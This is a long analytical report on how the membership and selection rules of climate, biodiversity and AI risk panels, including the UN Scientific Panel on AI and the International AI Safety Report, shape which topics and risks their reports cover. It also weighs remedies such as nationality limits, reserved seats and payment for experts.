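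Training is only a rough guide to opinion, however. Corbera and colleagues measured careers and co-authorship, not the authors' views on climate policy. Two economists who studied under the same professor can still disagree about whether India or Germany should cut emissions faster. The study gives good reason to doubt that a new nationality on a panel brings a new viewpoint, but it doesn't rule it out.

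### Did authors' origins change the reports?

The evidence on this is limited to a study of cited sources, interviews with authors, and a few disputes over framing. None of the studies covered here compares reports on the same subject by teams of different origins, or follows a disputed passage through its drafts to see who changed it.

*Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence* (Guibrunet, González-Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) examined the sources cited in IPBES's four-year assessment of how people value nature. The assessment's experts were citizens of 47 countries and spoke 51 languages. The researchers randomly sampled 1,682 of the 13,067 documents it cited and recorded each document's language and where its first author worked. Three-quarters of the first authors worked in the Western group of countries, and 96% of the documents were in English. Most of the languages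 the experts spoke didn't appear among the sources.

A team from 47 countries had therefore relied mostly on the same research that a team from five might have used. But when the authors searched for work on "good living", they added related terms such as *buen vivir* from South America and *ubuntu* from southern Africa. Some of these terms came from the authors' knowledge and from Indigenous experts, and they led to literature in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Reviews that relied on experts' judgement also found more work from Africa and Latin America than searches that followed a fixed procedure.

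These examples are the best evidence that authors' backgrounds can affect content, because they show how it happens. But without a less diverse team for comparison, nobody knows how much lower the non-Western share would otherwise have been. Guibrunet and colleagues had also all worked on the assessment, so they saw the process up close but had some interest in its success.

IPBES has gone further than the IPCC in giving Indigenous experts formal roles, and IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments* (2026) recommends that the IPCC take the same approach. But Indigenous contributions made up just under 1% of the documents cited in IPBES's values assessment.

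Saheb, an IPCC author, told Tandon that authors can officially cite work in any UN language, but that in practice everything is in English. She considered access to journals an even bigger problem, because universities in rich countries pay for subscriptions that many others can't afford. In an IPCC survey with 533 replies, 31% said problems with access to computers or research materials were a barrier, and only 65% agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Someone with relevant local knowledge may therefore be chosen as an author and still be unable to put that knowledge into the report.

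Some insiders don't expect diversity to change the text much. In an interview for Standring and Lidskog (2021), *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, one person involved in choosing authors said that six well-chosen white European men could write a very good report, but that it would have only a fraction of the impact because readers wouldn't see it as representing the world's scientists. The same person described choosing authors in three stages: a vote on scientific merit, additions for regional balance and diversity, and a final search for missing disciplines. In this account, the selectors thought of gaps in content mainly as missing disciplines and sought regional balance for other reasons.

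Disputes over framing suggest a larger effect, at least on which questions come up. The IPCC relies on computer models that project how economies and emissions might change. According to The Intercept (2022), Saheb was distressed that the global South stays poor in these projections while the North stays rich. The projections also have the South converting large areas of land to absorb emissions caused mainly by the North. African Arguments' *We’re not quite there yet* (2024) reports that many Southern scientists have raised similar concerns.

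Saheb was a lead author of the volume that used these scenarios, but that did not let her remove the assumptions she objected to. IPCC authors assess scenarios that modelling teams have already published. They can criticise a scenario's assumptions in the report, but they cannot include a fairer scenario until one has been published. A count by workplace also fits her case poorly, because it would record her as an author from France.

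What authors study may matter more than where they come from. The IPCC's 2014 volume on the impacts of climate change had 309 authors, nine of whom had published on climate change and Indigenous peoples. Those nine worked on six of the 30 chapters, and these six covered Indigenous peoples more often and in more depth than the rest. The chapters on polar regions and human security, both among the six, mentioned Indigenous peoples the most, 59 and 58 times.

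The match was far from perfect. The chapter on Australasia had no such author but had the third-most mentions, at 38, while the chapter on land and freshwater ecosystems had one but no mentions. The IPCC may also have put these experts on chapters that would have covered the subject anyway, since it would be hard to write about the Arctic without mentioning the people who live there.

Scholars also disagree about how much the choice of authors could achieve. *Actors, activities and forms of authority in the IPCC* describes research linking uneven participation to gaps in knowledge about some of the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Some scholars hold the IPCC responsible, while others point to national income and research spending, which the IPCC can't change. PreventionWeb's *ANALYSIS-Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations* partly supports the second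 explanation, since researchers in developed countries carry out most climate research. Countries with little research money tend to have few authors and few studies, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that one causes the other.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

Governments have much more control over the IPCC than over the AI panels. Besides approving the summaries line by line, they agree the scope of each assessment, elect its scientific leaders and nominate its authors, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. A national office usually decides which applications to send to the IPCC, and Standring told Tandon that in some countries applicants must be "friendly" to the government. An IPCC author's nationality may therefore reflect a government's choice as well as a person's background. The UN Panel's members applied through an open call, and Bengio chooses the writers of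 the International AI Safety Report.

Government control makes it harder to isolate the effect of authors. If a summary gives more space to poor countries' concerns, the reason could be a Kenyan author or the Kenyan delegation in the approval meeting. The full chapters are a better test of authors' influence because, as Hughes argues in *Order of scientific assessment*, government politics affects them less than it affects the outline and the summary. AI panels have no such approval meeting, so authors' choices could affect their reports more than they affect the IPCC's. Without that meeting, countries that have no authors also have no later chance to insist on a change.

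The other difference is that climate and biodiversity authors have years to search for neglected studies and answer thousands of comments. The IPCC produces its main reports about every six years (Pearce and Mahony 2023, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*), and the sixth cycle took seven. The first draft of the IPBES values assessment received 2,836 comments. A team that publishes every year has less time to find and translate a study from Senegal, so the same mix of nationalities might bring in fewer new sources.

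The share of IPCC authors from the global South rose from about 10% in 1990 to 42% in the teams chosen in 2025, an average of less than one percentage point a year. IPCC assessments are years apart, and the increase became clear only over several of them. The three editions of the International AI Safety Report cover too short a period to tell whether the fall in its share of writers from outside the West will last.

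## Does membership explain which risks the reports adopt?

Four documents published between September 2024 and July 2026 each set out which AI risks matter, so their teams' choices can be compared. Research on climate and biodiversity panels has not made this kind of comparison. It is a rough one, because the teams also worked under different mandates, rules and deadlines, and any of these could explain a difference that looks like the result of membership.

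### Four lists of risks

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI arranged its 2024 list of risks by who or what is vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2025; Bengio et al., 2026) sort risks by how the harm comes about. The UN Panel divided its July 2026 report into seven domains, including economic implications and human rights.

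In the table, "heading" means a chapter or section title covers the risk, and "listed" means the risk appears in the UN Advisory Body's list. A dash means neither, although the risk may still come up elsewhere in the document.

| Risk | UN Advisory Body, 2024 | Safety Report, 2025 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | – | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Loss of control | – | Heading | Heading | Discussed |
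| Cyberattacks | – | Heading | Heading | Discussed |
| Biological and chemical harm | Listed | Heading | Heading | Discussed |
| Fake content and manipulation | Listed | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Jobs | Listed | Heading | Heading | Discussed |
| Human autonomy | Listed | – | Heading | Heading |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Heading | – | Discussed |
| Privacy | Listed | Heading | – | Discussed |
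| Copyright | Listed | Heading | – | Two passing mentions |
| Environment | Listed | Heading | – | Heading |
| Concentration of markets or power | Listed | Heading | – | Heading |
| Dependency and unequal access | Listed | Heading | – | Heading |
| Gaps between languages | – | – | – | Heading |
| Children | Listed | – | – | Heading |
| Military use | Listed | – | – | Excluded |

Only three of these risks have a place in all four documents: biological and chemical harm, fake content and manipulation, and jobs.

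Some of the gaps follow from how each body sorted the risks. A list arranged by cause splits harms to children across headings, because a sexual deepfake of a child falls under malicious use, while a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts looks more like a malfunction. A list arranged by who could be harmed has an obvious place for both. The same experts could therefore produce different headings if they sorted the risks differently.

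### What the 2026 edition left out

The two editions of the International AI Safety Report make the best comparison because they share a chair, a host and a basic structure. Their contents pages also show how much space each kind of risk received.

| Part of the chapter on risks | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 26 | 26 |
| Malfunctions | 22 | 13 |
| Systemic risks | 39 | 12 |
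| Open-weight models | 8 | Moved to another chapter |
| **Total** | **95** | **51** |

The 2026 edition dropped the sections on bias, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Those six sections had taken up 38 pages, or 40% of the 2025 chapter. The environment alone had 11 pages, one more than loss of control. Malicious use kept all of its space, so its share of the chapter rose from 27% to 51%. The 2026 edition also added a seven-page section on risks to human autonomy, such as relying too heavily on AI.

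A report can drop a section heading and still cover the subject. Bengio and colleagues still report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But a finance minister looking for an assessment of dependence on foreign AI would no longer find a section on it.

Most of the report's advisers stayed the same. Of the 24 senior advisers in 2026, 23 had advised on the 2025 edition. Of the 33 people that governments and international organisations had nominated to Bengio's advisory panel by January 2025, 27 were still on it in July, when the planning phase for the next edition ended. If these two groups had determined which risks the report covers, the list should have barely changed.

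The writers changed much more, as only 13 of the 33 had worked on the previous edition. Those who left included Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy used to train language models, and Deborah Raji, known for auditing facial recognition software for bias. The next edition had no section on the environment or on bias, as one would expect if writers' specialties influence what a report covers.

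The choice of risks could also have shaped the membership. Bengio decides both the scope and who joins the writing group, so he may have narrowed the scope first and then had less need for specialists in energy or bias. The dates of individual appointments would help to settle this, but the published documents don't give them. Susan Leavy, who has co-written a survey of gender bias in AI, advised on both editions, and the section on bias still disappeared, which suggests that having an expert adviser wasn't enough to keep a subject in.

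The writers' countries explain even less. The number working outside Europe, the United States and Canada fell from two to one, too small a change to account for the loss of 38 pages.

### The stated reasons

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation" but do not name the people they consulted. They attribute the narrower scope to uncertainty about emerging risks and a wish not to duplicate the UN Panel's work.

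The argument from uncertainty fits loss of control, where experts disagree widely, but it doesn't clearly explain why the reports kept risks to jobs and dropped risks to the environment. The UN Panel says the evidence on both is too thin for confident conclusions.

The wish to avoid overlap is plausible, but the timing fits poorly. The General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025, after the planning phase of the 2026 edition had ended, although governments had promised such a panel a year earlier. Its members first met in March 2026, a month after the edition came out. Bengio's team was therefore leaving subjects to a body that had not yet decided what to cover.

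The UN Panel picked up only some of these risks. Its report has substantial sections on concentrated power and on countries' capacity to influence AI. It covers the environment in a few short passages, compared with 11 pages in the 2025 edition, though the panel has proposed a separate brief on the subject. Copyright has almost disappeared from both reports. The two remaining mentions concern the legal clarity that investors in data centres need and how copyright law should adapt to AI.

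Length may have mattered too. Bengio wanted the 2026 edition to be more accessible, and it reached its conclusion on page 146, compared with page 214 in the 2025 edition. Cutting about a third of the text would have meant leaving some material out, even if members thought it was important.

The host may also have influenced the choice of risks. The British institute that supplies most of the secretariat replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, the month planning began. Weapons, cyberattacks and crime, the subjects closest to the institute's new focus, kept their sections. However, no published document links the name change to the choice of sections, and the section on human autonomy doesn't fit a narrower security agenda.

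### What the UN Panel's mandate settled in advance

Military AI is the clearest case of something other than membership determining a report's content. Three-quarters of the experts in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's 2024 poll were concerned about it. The Advisory Body called for states to ban systems that select and attack targets on their own, and supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly then confined the UN Panel to non-military matters six months before appointing its 40 members, so the restriction would have applied whoever was chosen.

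The limit also affects other subjects. The United Nations report treats military chemical and biological misuse as outside the mandate. It therefore discusses terrorists or criminals who might use AI to make a pathogen, but not a state weapons programme that might do the same.

Removing the General Assembly's restriction might not have been enough to bring military AI in. The International AI Safety Report isn't subject to that restriction, yet neither edition has a section on military AI.

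The mandate also covers the opportunities and impacts of AI, not only its risks, so the UN Panel's report has a chapter on science, health, education and agriculture that has no counterpart among the other report's risk sections. When governments appointed the panel's members, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted the voice of developing countries to be heard, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Five months later, the panel's report had a section on the capacity to influence AI development. The panel may have been responding to China, or its members may have considered the subject important anyway.

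The UN's earlier work is another likely source. In 2024, the UN Advisory Body had already listed technological dependency and concentrated power. It also discussed children separately and recommended assessing how AI systems affect them, as the UN Panel now does. Both bodies count 118 countries left out of major discussions on AI governance, though the UN Panel credits the figure to the UN's trade and development agency.

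UN staff also supported the drafting. Of the nine rapporteurs, two came from the human rights office, two from the International Telecommunication Union, and three from UNESCO, which works on education and culture. Those agencies' concerns are prominent in the report, but the UN hasn't published the drafts that would show what the rapporteurs contributed.

### One chair, two reports

At least five of the UN Panel's 40 members have also had a named role in the International AI Safety Report:

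- Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.
- Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the 2025 and 2026 editions.
- Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on the advisory panel in 2025.
- Hoda Heidari was a writer for the 2025 edition.

The overlap extends to the UN Panel's staff and its members' colleagues. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was also the UN's nominee on the advisory panel for the report by Bengio and colleagues. Liming Zhu represented Australia on the 2026 advisory panel, according to the Australian government's page on that report. Zhu works at CSIRO with UN Panel member Qinghua Lu, and the UN Panel cites two papers they wrote together.

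Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and is one of two co-chairs of the UN Panel, but only the UN Panel's report has sections on children, languages and unequal access. This difference suggests that the chair alone doesn't determine which risks a report covers. It doesn't prove that a chair has little influence, because Bengio has the final say only on the International AI Safety Report. On the UN Panel, he needs the broad agreement of the other members.

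His other report did influence the UN Panel's text, which cites the 2026 edition, or the short October 2025 update to the 2025 edition, in at least eight places. The citations concern AI capabilities, companies' control over safety testing, alignment, biological threats, governance and the misuse of open models. The UN Panel also adopts the 2026 edition's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late. The chapters on the economy, human rights and culture never cite his report, so the shared material is concentrated in the subjects where the two reports already overlap.

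### Members' own research

The best evidence for an effect of membership is in the UN Panel's reference list. At least 17 of its 386 entries name a panel member as an author. The true number is probably higher, because many entries with long author lists omit some names. Nine members appear in the 17 entries, including Bengio in five and Schölkopf and Sonia Livingstone in three each.

The report cites these works where it discusses their subjects. Livingstone's three publications support the discussion of children's rights. The report cites a paper on languages and AI that Anna Korhonen co-wrote in five places, including for the estimate that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems. Other examples are Tuka Alhanai's work on African languages, Bilal Mateen's study of an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya and Rita Orji's research on persuasion.

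This pattern suggests that a member's field of expertise matters more than their nationality. Livingstone is listed under the United Kingdom and Korhonen under Finland, yet their work supports two of the subjects that most clearly distinguish the UN Panel's report from Bengio's. A count of Global South members would not have predicted either contribution.

The children's section also shows the limits of this evidence. The subject was on the UN's agenda before Livingstone joined, so a panel without her might still have covered it. Her presence better explains the section's details, such as the concern about AI toys that form emotional bonds with young children. Panel members also normally cite their own work. Experts join panels because they have published on the subject, and leaving out a relevant study because a member wrote it would make the report worse.

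The United Nations report describes a health assistant that reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". Its source is a trade magazine article about a product from Sber Health, part of the Russian group whose bank employs the panel member Andrei Neznamov. The text names neither the product nor the company. No published record shows who proposed each source, so readers can't tell whether a panel member suggested this article or it came from a routine search.

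### Does the UN Panel overstate catastrophic risk?

Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers who questioned the panel's donors, also argue that its report focuses on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers structural inequalities and the harms of existing systems in much less depth. This emphasis, they write, mirrors "the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They object that the panel hasn't explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis is a considered judgement or a side effect of who was on the panel. They don't doubt those members' integrity.

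The complaint about method is sound, since the report contains no such explanation. The description of its content is less convincing. Only two of the eight main evidence sections focus on frontier systems. One covers measuring their capabilities, and the other covers AI agents, which can act with little supervision. The remaining six cover concentrated development, uneven languages and evidence, the AI divide, the conditions for useful AI, false information, and human rights. The executive summary's discussion of risks begins with child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, and covers catastrophic outcomes later.

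The emphasis the critics describe is easier to find in the publicity. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science can't guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Ressa, a journalist with no research agenda in AI safety, warned of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species", which suggests that concern about catastrophic risk isn't limited to a few computer scientists. Gill spoke instead about inequality and dependence.

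The panel may also have given frontier risks prominence because the evidence for them had become stronger, and a panel with different members would have seen the same evidence. In the UN Advisory Body's May 2024 poll, experts ranked AI systems acting on their own near the bottom. Two years later, the UN Panel reported that the best models could reproduce 83.1% of known software flaws in a test of 1,507 tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

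Stronger evidence that a model can do something dangerous doesn't show how that danger compares with others. Someone still has to weigh a possible attack on a power grid against the present exclusion of most languages, and the panel hasn't published criteria for doing so. The critics' explanation and the evidence-based one could both be partly right, because specialists in frontier AI are also the people most likely to notice new results about it.

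### Whose evidence the panels use

Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN Panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" for its claims about capabilities. Some of the Panel's references support this. It cites a blog post by Google's chief executive for the statement that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and it relies largely on Anthropic's publications for its account of how one of Anthropic's models found decades-old software flaws.

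The critics' category of developer-adjacent evidence is broad, though. Their example is an estimate of how fast AI agents are improving at long tasks, which the UN Panel takes mainly from METR, a non-profit that runs its own tests. Mozilla's figures come from its own use of the model, and it can count its own bug fixes. Both organisations have different interests from a company announcing its latest product.

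Relying on AI companies for data could affect which risks a panel covers, even if none of its members works for them. The companies publish frequent and detailed results on hacking, coding and biology, but none has a similar reason to measure whether Senegal relies too heavily on foreign models. A panel that gives most space to the subjects with the most data will therefore tend to follow the companies' research priorities. But a panel that left out their data would miss risks that nobody else can yet measure.

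Counting the cited sources by country would help separate the members' influence from that of the available research. The UN Panel's members come from 37 countries, but all except three of its 386 references have English titles. Of those three, two have Russian titles and one has a French title. This suggests that the varied membership did little to widen the range of languages cited, but a title doesn't show where the research was done or who did it.

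A proper count would first have to remove duplicates, since more than 30 works appear at least twice in the list, including the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Each remaining source would then need at least two countries, one for where the researchers work and one for the place their research is about, because the two can differ. For example, the UN Panel describes an experiment on AI tutoring with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, but an earlier version of the paper was a working paper of the Wharton School in the United States.

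The next step would be to compare the sources the two reports cite on a subject both cover, such as jobs. If the UN Panel cited research from the same countries as Bengio's much less international team, the limit would probably be what research has been published. If the Panel's sources came from more countries, its members might have made a difference, although the UN's rapporteurs could also have suggested the additional sources. Comparing the full source lists would be misleading, because a report with a section on African languages will cite more research about Africa.

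### What a causal test would need

Comparing the four documents can't isolate the effect of membership, because too much else differs between them. The UN Panel and the 2026 International AI Safety Report differ in their members, but also in their mandates, secretariats, deadlines and ways of reaching decisions. With two reports and at least five differences, many explanations for which risks each report adopts fit equally well.

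An experiment could isolate the effect of membership. Researchers would recruit qualified experts and form small panels that differed in one respect, such as the share of members working in the Global South. Each panel would get the same mandate, studies and time to outline a report and rank its risks. Assessors who didn't know the panels' composition would then code the outlines.

Testing experimentally whether membership affects which risks a panel adopts would take many panels. Suppose that 30% of panels with one kind of membership included technological dependency among their main risks, compared with 60% of panels with another kind. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 42 panels of each kind. With five people on each, that makes 420 experts, which is a large number, though the UN received more than 2,600 applications for its panel. Nationality,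 workplace and discipline would each need a separate experiment, because a single comparison that changed all three couldn't show which one mattered.

Such panels would be artificial, because nobody's reputation or national interest would depend on a practice report. Records from real panels would be a useful check. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish meeting summaries, evidence submissions and its responses to expert feedback. If researchers also had successive drafts, they could trace when a subject was added, who proposed it and whether it stayed in. They could also use members' earlier publications to predict which subjects each would support, and register those predictions before seeing the drafts, because afterwards it is too easy to find a member whose research matches any given passage.

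The UN Panel's members finish their terms in 2029. If the General Assembly then appoints mostly new people but keeps the mandate and secretariat, researchers can check whether the subjects of the panel's reports change too. They would still have to allow for three years of progress in AI, perhaps by comparing any changes with those in other reports whose authors stayed the same.

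## How should members of an AI risk panel be chosen?

The UN Panel's members serve until February 2029, but governments may be able to change the rules for choosing them before then. Under the panel's founding resolution, the General Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference at a review scheduled for 2027. Bengio has more freedom with the International AI Safety Report because he appoints its writers himself.

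### What each method favours

A chair who picks the writers, as Bengio does, can form a team within weeks and fill specific gaps, for example by inviting a virologist to work on a chapter about biological weapons. But people tend to invite those they already know, and outsiders have no way to apply.

Each participating government nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, whatever the country's size or research budget. A ministry may also take a report more seriously if its country's nominee has commented on it. But governments often nominate officials, who made up 16 of the 30 country nominees in January 2025, and a government can pass over a scientist who has criticised it.

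An open call reaches people whom neither a chair nor a ministry would have thought of. The United Nations required applications in English, with a CV of up to three pages, for an unpaid three-year post. Those terms favour researchers whose employers treat such work as part of the job. With thousands of applicants, an open call also gives most of the power to whoever draws up the shortlist.

### How governments negotiated the UN Panel's rules

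Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of negotiations in 2025, during which the selection procedure changed repeatedly. A dash in the table means the draft or its published summary mentions no such rule.

| Version | Who would choose the members | Limit of two members per | Nominations by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | A selection committee would oversee open nominations | – | – |
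| 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers | – | – |
| 15 May | A committee of 20, half nominated by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General | – | For the committee |
| 4 June | The Secretary-General would recommend 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them | – | "Due consideration" |
| 24 June | As on 4 June | Nationality | "Due consideration" |
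| 17 July | As on 4 June | Affiliation | – |
| 26 August (final) | As on 4 June | Nationality or affiliation | "Due consideration" |

The February entry comes from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The March and May entries come from *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, two summaries by the civil society project CADE. The later entries come from the drafts and the final resolution.

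Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes that the panel's independence from governments was contentious. The developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and more involvement in nominating experts. According to Oweke, the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

This is one negotiator's account, but the public statements broadly fit it. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the EU stressed the panel's scientific independence, while the Group of 77 and China said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Iran took a harder line, saying that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But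 Questions Linger*).

The draft of 4 June drew complaints from opposite directions. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) criticised it as more "state-centric", partly because it dropped the appointment committee. The Group of 77 and China said it couldn't support the draft. Governments would lose their ten nominees on the committee but gain a vote on the final list. The Secretary-General would gain the most, since he would draw up the whole list.

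On 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025), Costa Rica's lead negotiator, circulated a "final draft" under a silence procedure, meaning the text would stand unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government evidently objected, because the Assembly adopted a different text in August.

That text restored two rules missing from the July draft, the nationality limit and the reference to government nominations. The drafts don't show who asked for them, though Oweke's bloc had wanted government nominations. Under the July wording, 20 institutions in a single country could have supplied all 40 members, with only a general requirement for geographic balance to prevent it.

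The outcome gives governments less control than they have over the climate panel. It more closely resembles the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose members the General Assembly appoints. Governments supply that committee with data and review its drafts but don't approve its reports, according to Pouget and colleagues, who thought this model would suit AI poorly because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

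### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates independently: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

The United Nations says the same three bodies now help run the panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments had wanted to insulate the panel from the UN system as well, because UN bodies compete with one another for mandates and money. The rules that limited governments' role in selection therefore gave much of the work to organisations that governments also distrusted. The UN published its criteria but appears not to have published a shortlist or any scores, so outsiders can't tell how much nationality counted.

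Governments also nominated candidates. Ukraine's delegate described the member Ukraine objected to as the Russian Federation's nominee, so at least one of the 40 members had a government's backing. The UN doesn't seem to have said how many others did.

The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote.

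The United States and Paraguay were the two opponents. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. No selection method could have addressed that objection. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the United States also complained that the selection lacked transparency, which a different procedure could have addressed. The UN's summary of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay.

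Governments had 40 names for 40 seats and voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, and could register this in the vote only by withholding support from all 40. Voting on each name would give governments a real choice, but it would also let a majority remove a scientist for political reasons. The Group of 77 and China seemed satisfied with the result. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) acknowledges the Secretary-General's efforts to achieve broad geographical representation and expresses regret that a vote took place.

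### Should a panel mirror the people affected?

People who would suffer from a risk have a reasonable claim to a say in whether officials take it seriously, but a panel of 40 can't give everyone that say. The UN Panel's members come from 37 countries, so 156 UN member states have no national on it. Nor can one Indian member speak for more than 1.4 billion people, and the rules don't require members to speak for their countries' populations.

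Governments still care about having one of their citizens on the panel. At the co-chairs' briefing in June 2026, Poland's delegate expressed pride that a Polish citizen was a member. Brazil's delegate said Teresa Ludermir embodied the approach to AI that Brazil had consistently advocated, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A government may be more willing to use a report if one of its citizens helped to write it, even if that person never raised a national concern. This is a good reason to spread seats across many countries, though it concerns trust in the report rather than its accuracy.

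Anyone who wants a panel to represent the world's population also has to decide which traits matter. In the UN Advisory Body's poll, men and women differed more in their level of concern than Western and non-Western experts did. The UN Panel has 19 women and 21 men, which is close to the balance in the world's population. But a panel of professors could not resemble that population in income or education.

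### Should expertise come first?

The main alternative is to choose the best experts and accept whatever mix of countries results. But people build expertise in AI where there is money and computing power. Oweke adds that industry funds much of the research, which steers it towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. A panel chosen for its members' publications would probably share those priorities.

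This is hard to avoid for tests of frontier models, but researchers who study labour markets, schools or courts work in every region. The UN's call invited specialists in public policy, international law and AI's economic effects, yet most of the members chosen have technical backgrounds. The call's wording therefore didn't cause the narrow range of disciplines. The cause could have been who applied or whom the reviewers preferred.

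Expertise can also conflict with independence. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended barring current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee, along with people who earn significant consulting income from either. They would allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The ban could exclude up to 11 of the present UN Panel's 40 members, since eight work at companies and three at state bodies. Excluding one of them, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft in Kenya, would reduce the number of members working in Africa from three to two.

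### Do nationality limits keep out strong candidates?

Rahimi-Midani argues that the limit of two members per nationality or affiliation may exclude "world-class talent", especially people with two nationalities or posts at several institutions. This must sometimes be true, since the third-best American applicant could easily be stronger than the best applicant from a country with little AI research.

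The loss is probably small in a pool this large. Even if only one applicant in ten was fully qualified, the UN had 260 qualified people for 40 seats. A panel also needs a mix of subjects, so a third American expert in machine learning might add less than a labour economist from elsewhere. The UN could help settle this by publishing how many shortlisted candidates the limit ruled out, without naming them.

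The rule's other weakness is that it doesn't limit how many members work in the same country. All 40 could work in the United States without breaking either limit if they held 20 nationalities and worked at 20 institutions. The actual panel is far from that extreme, but at least seven of its nine members in the United States count towards other countries.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Limiting the UN Panel to two members working in any one country, in addition to the nationality limit, would change it more than any other remedy discussed here. Seven seats held by people working in the United States and two held by people working in Britain would have to go to people working elsewhere. The effective number of countries where members work would rise from 12.3 to between 23.5 and 32, depending on whether those nine seats went to countries that already had one member or to countries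 that had none.

A limit of two members per country of work would mainly disadvantage emigrants. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis would compete with American citizens for the two American places. The UN could avoid this by setting a minimum instead, for instance that at least a quarter of members work in low- and middle-income countries. It would also need a rule for people with posts in two countries, such as Maria Ressa. There is no good evidence yet on what either a limit or a minimum would do in practice.

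Reserving seats on the writing team would matter most for the International AI Safety Report, where experts from poorer countries mostly advise or review. If Bengio replaced three writers in the United States and three in Britain with six people from six countries not yet on the team, the effective number of countries would rise from 3.5 to about 6. He could do this without anyone negotiating a treaty or a resolution.

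The evidence for this remedy is indirect but better than for most of the others. The biodiversity panel's values assessment found additional literature because its authors knew terms such as *buen vivir*, and the UN Panel's report cites its own members' research on children and languages. Advisers seem to have less effect. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped its section on bias even though one of its advisers was an expert on gender bias.

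New writers could still be confined to a chapter on development. Morse and colleagues suggest balancing region, gender and discipline across all the working groups together, not within each one. That makes recruitment easier, but it could leave the group on dangerous capabilities as Western as before. The UN Panel reduced this problem by giving every member access to the drafts and meetings of all seven groups.

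Paying experts for their time would help people whose universities can't release them from teaching. Most UN Panel members had two or three meetings a week, and Ressa told the Assembly that the work had taken much more time than expected. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel, but that doesn't cover the cost of hiring someone to teach a member's classes.

The sums needn't be large. If employing a researcher cost $60,000 a year, buying one day a week of their time would cost $12,000. Doing this for all ten members who work in Group of 77 countries or China would cost $120,000 a year, about an eighth of the British government's latest contract with Mila. Some of the ten work in rich places such as Singapore and wouldn't need the help.

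Pay alone doesn't make a team more international, however. Britain pays for the writers of the International AI Safety Report, who come from far fewer countries than the unpaid members of the UN Panel. Pay would probably do more to help members contribute than to change who gets a seat. A donor who paid members' salaries would also raise harder questions about independence than one who paid for flights.

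Publishing minority views would show readers where members disagree despite an apparent consensus. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report already allow this. No UN Panel member could veto the panel's report, but before publication each could refuse to endorse it and have their disagreement stated at the end, though none did. The only known dissent in the International AI Safety Report is a brief one from Ireland in 2024.

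The members may have agreed. But Ressa called the UN Panel's report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which suggests some members would have gone further. Refusing to endorse a whole report is also a drastic way to object to one paragraph. Morse and colleagues propose that experts include "all credible positions" in the text, which would make expressing disagreement more routine. Someone would still have to decide which positions were credible, and a company or government could use the rule to make a well-supported finding look disputed.

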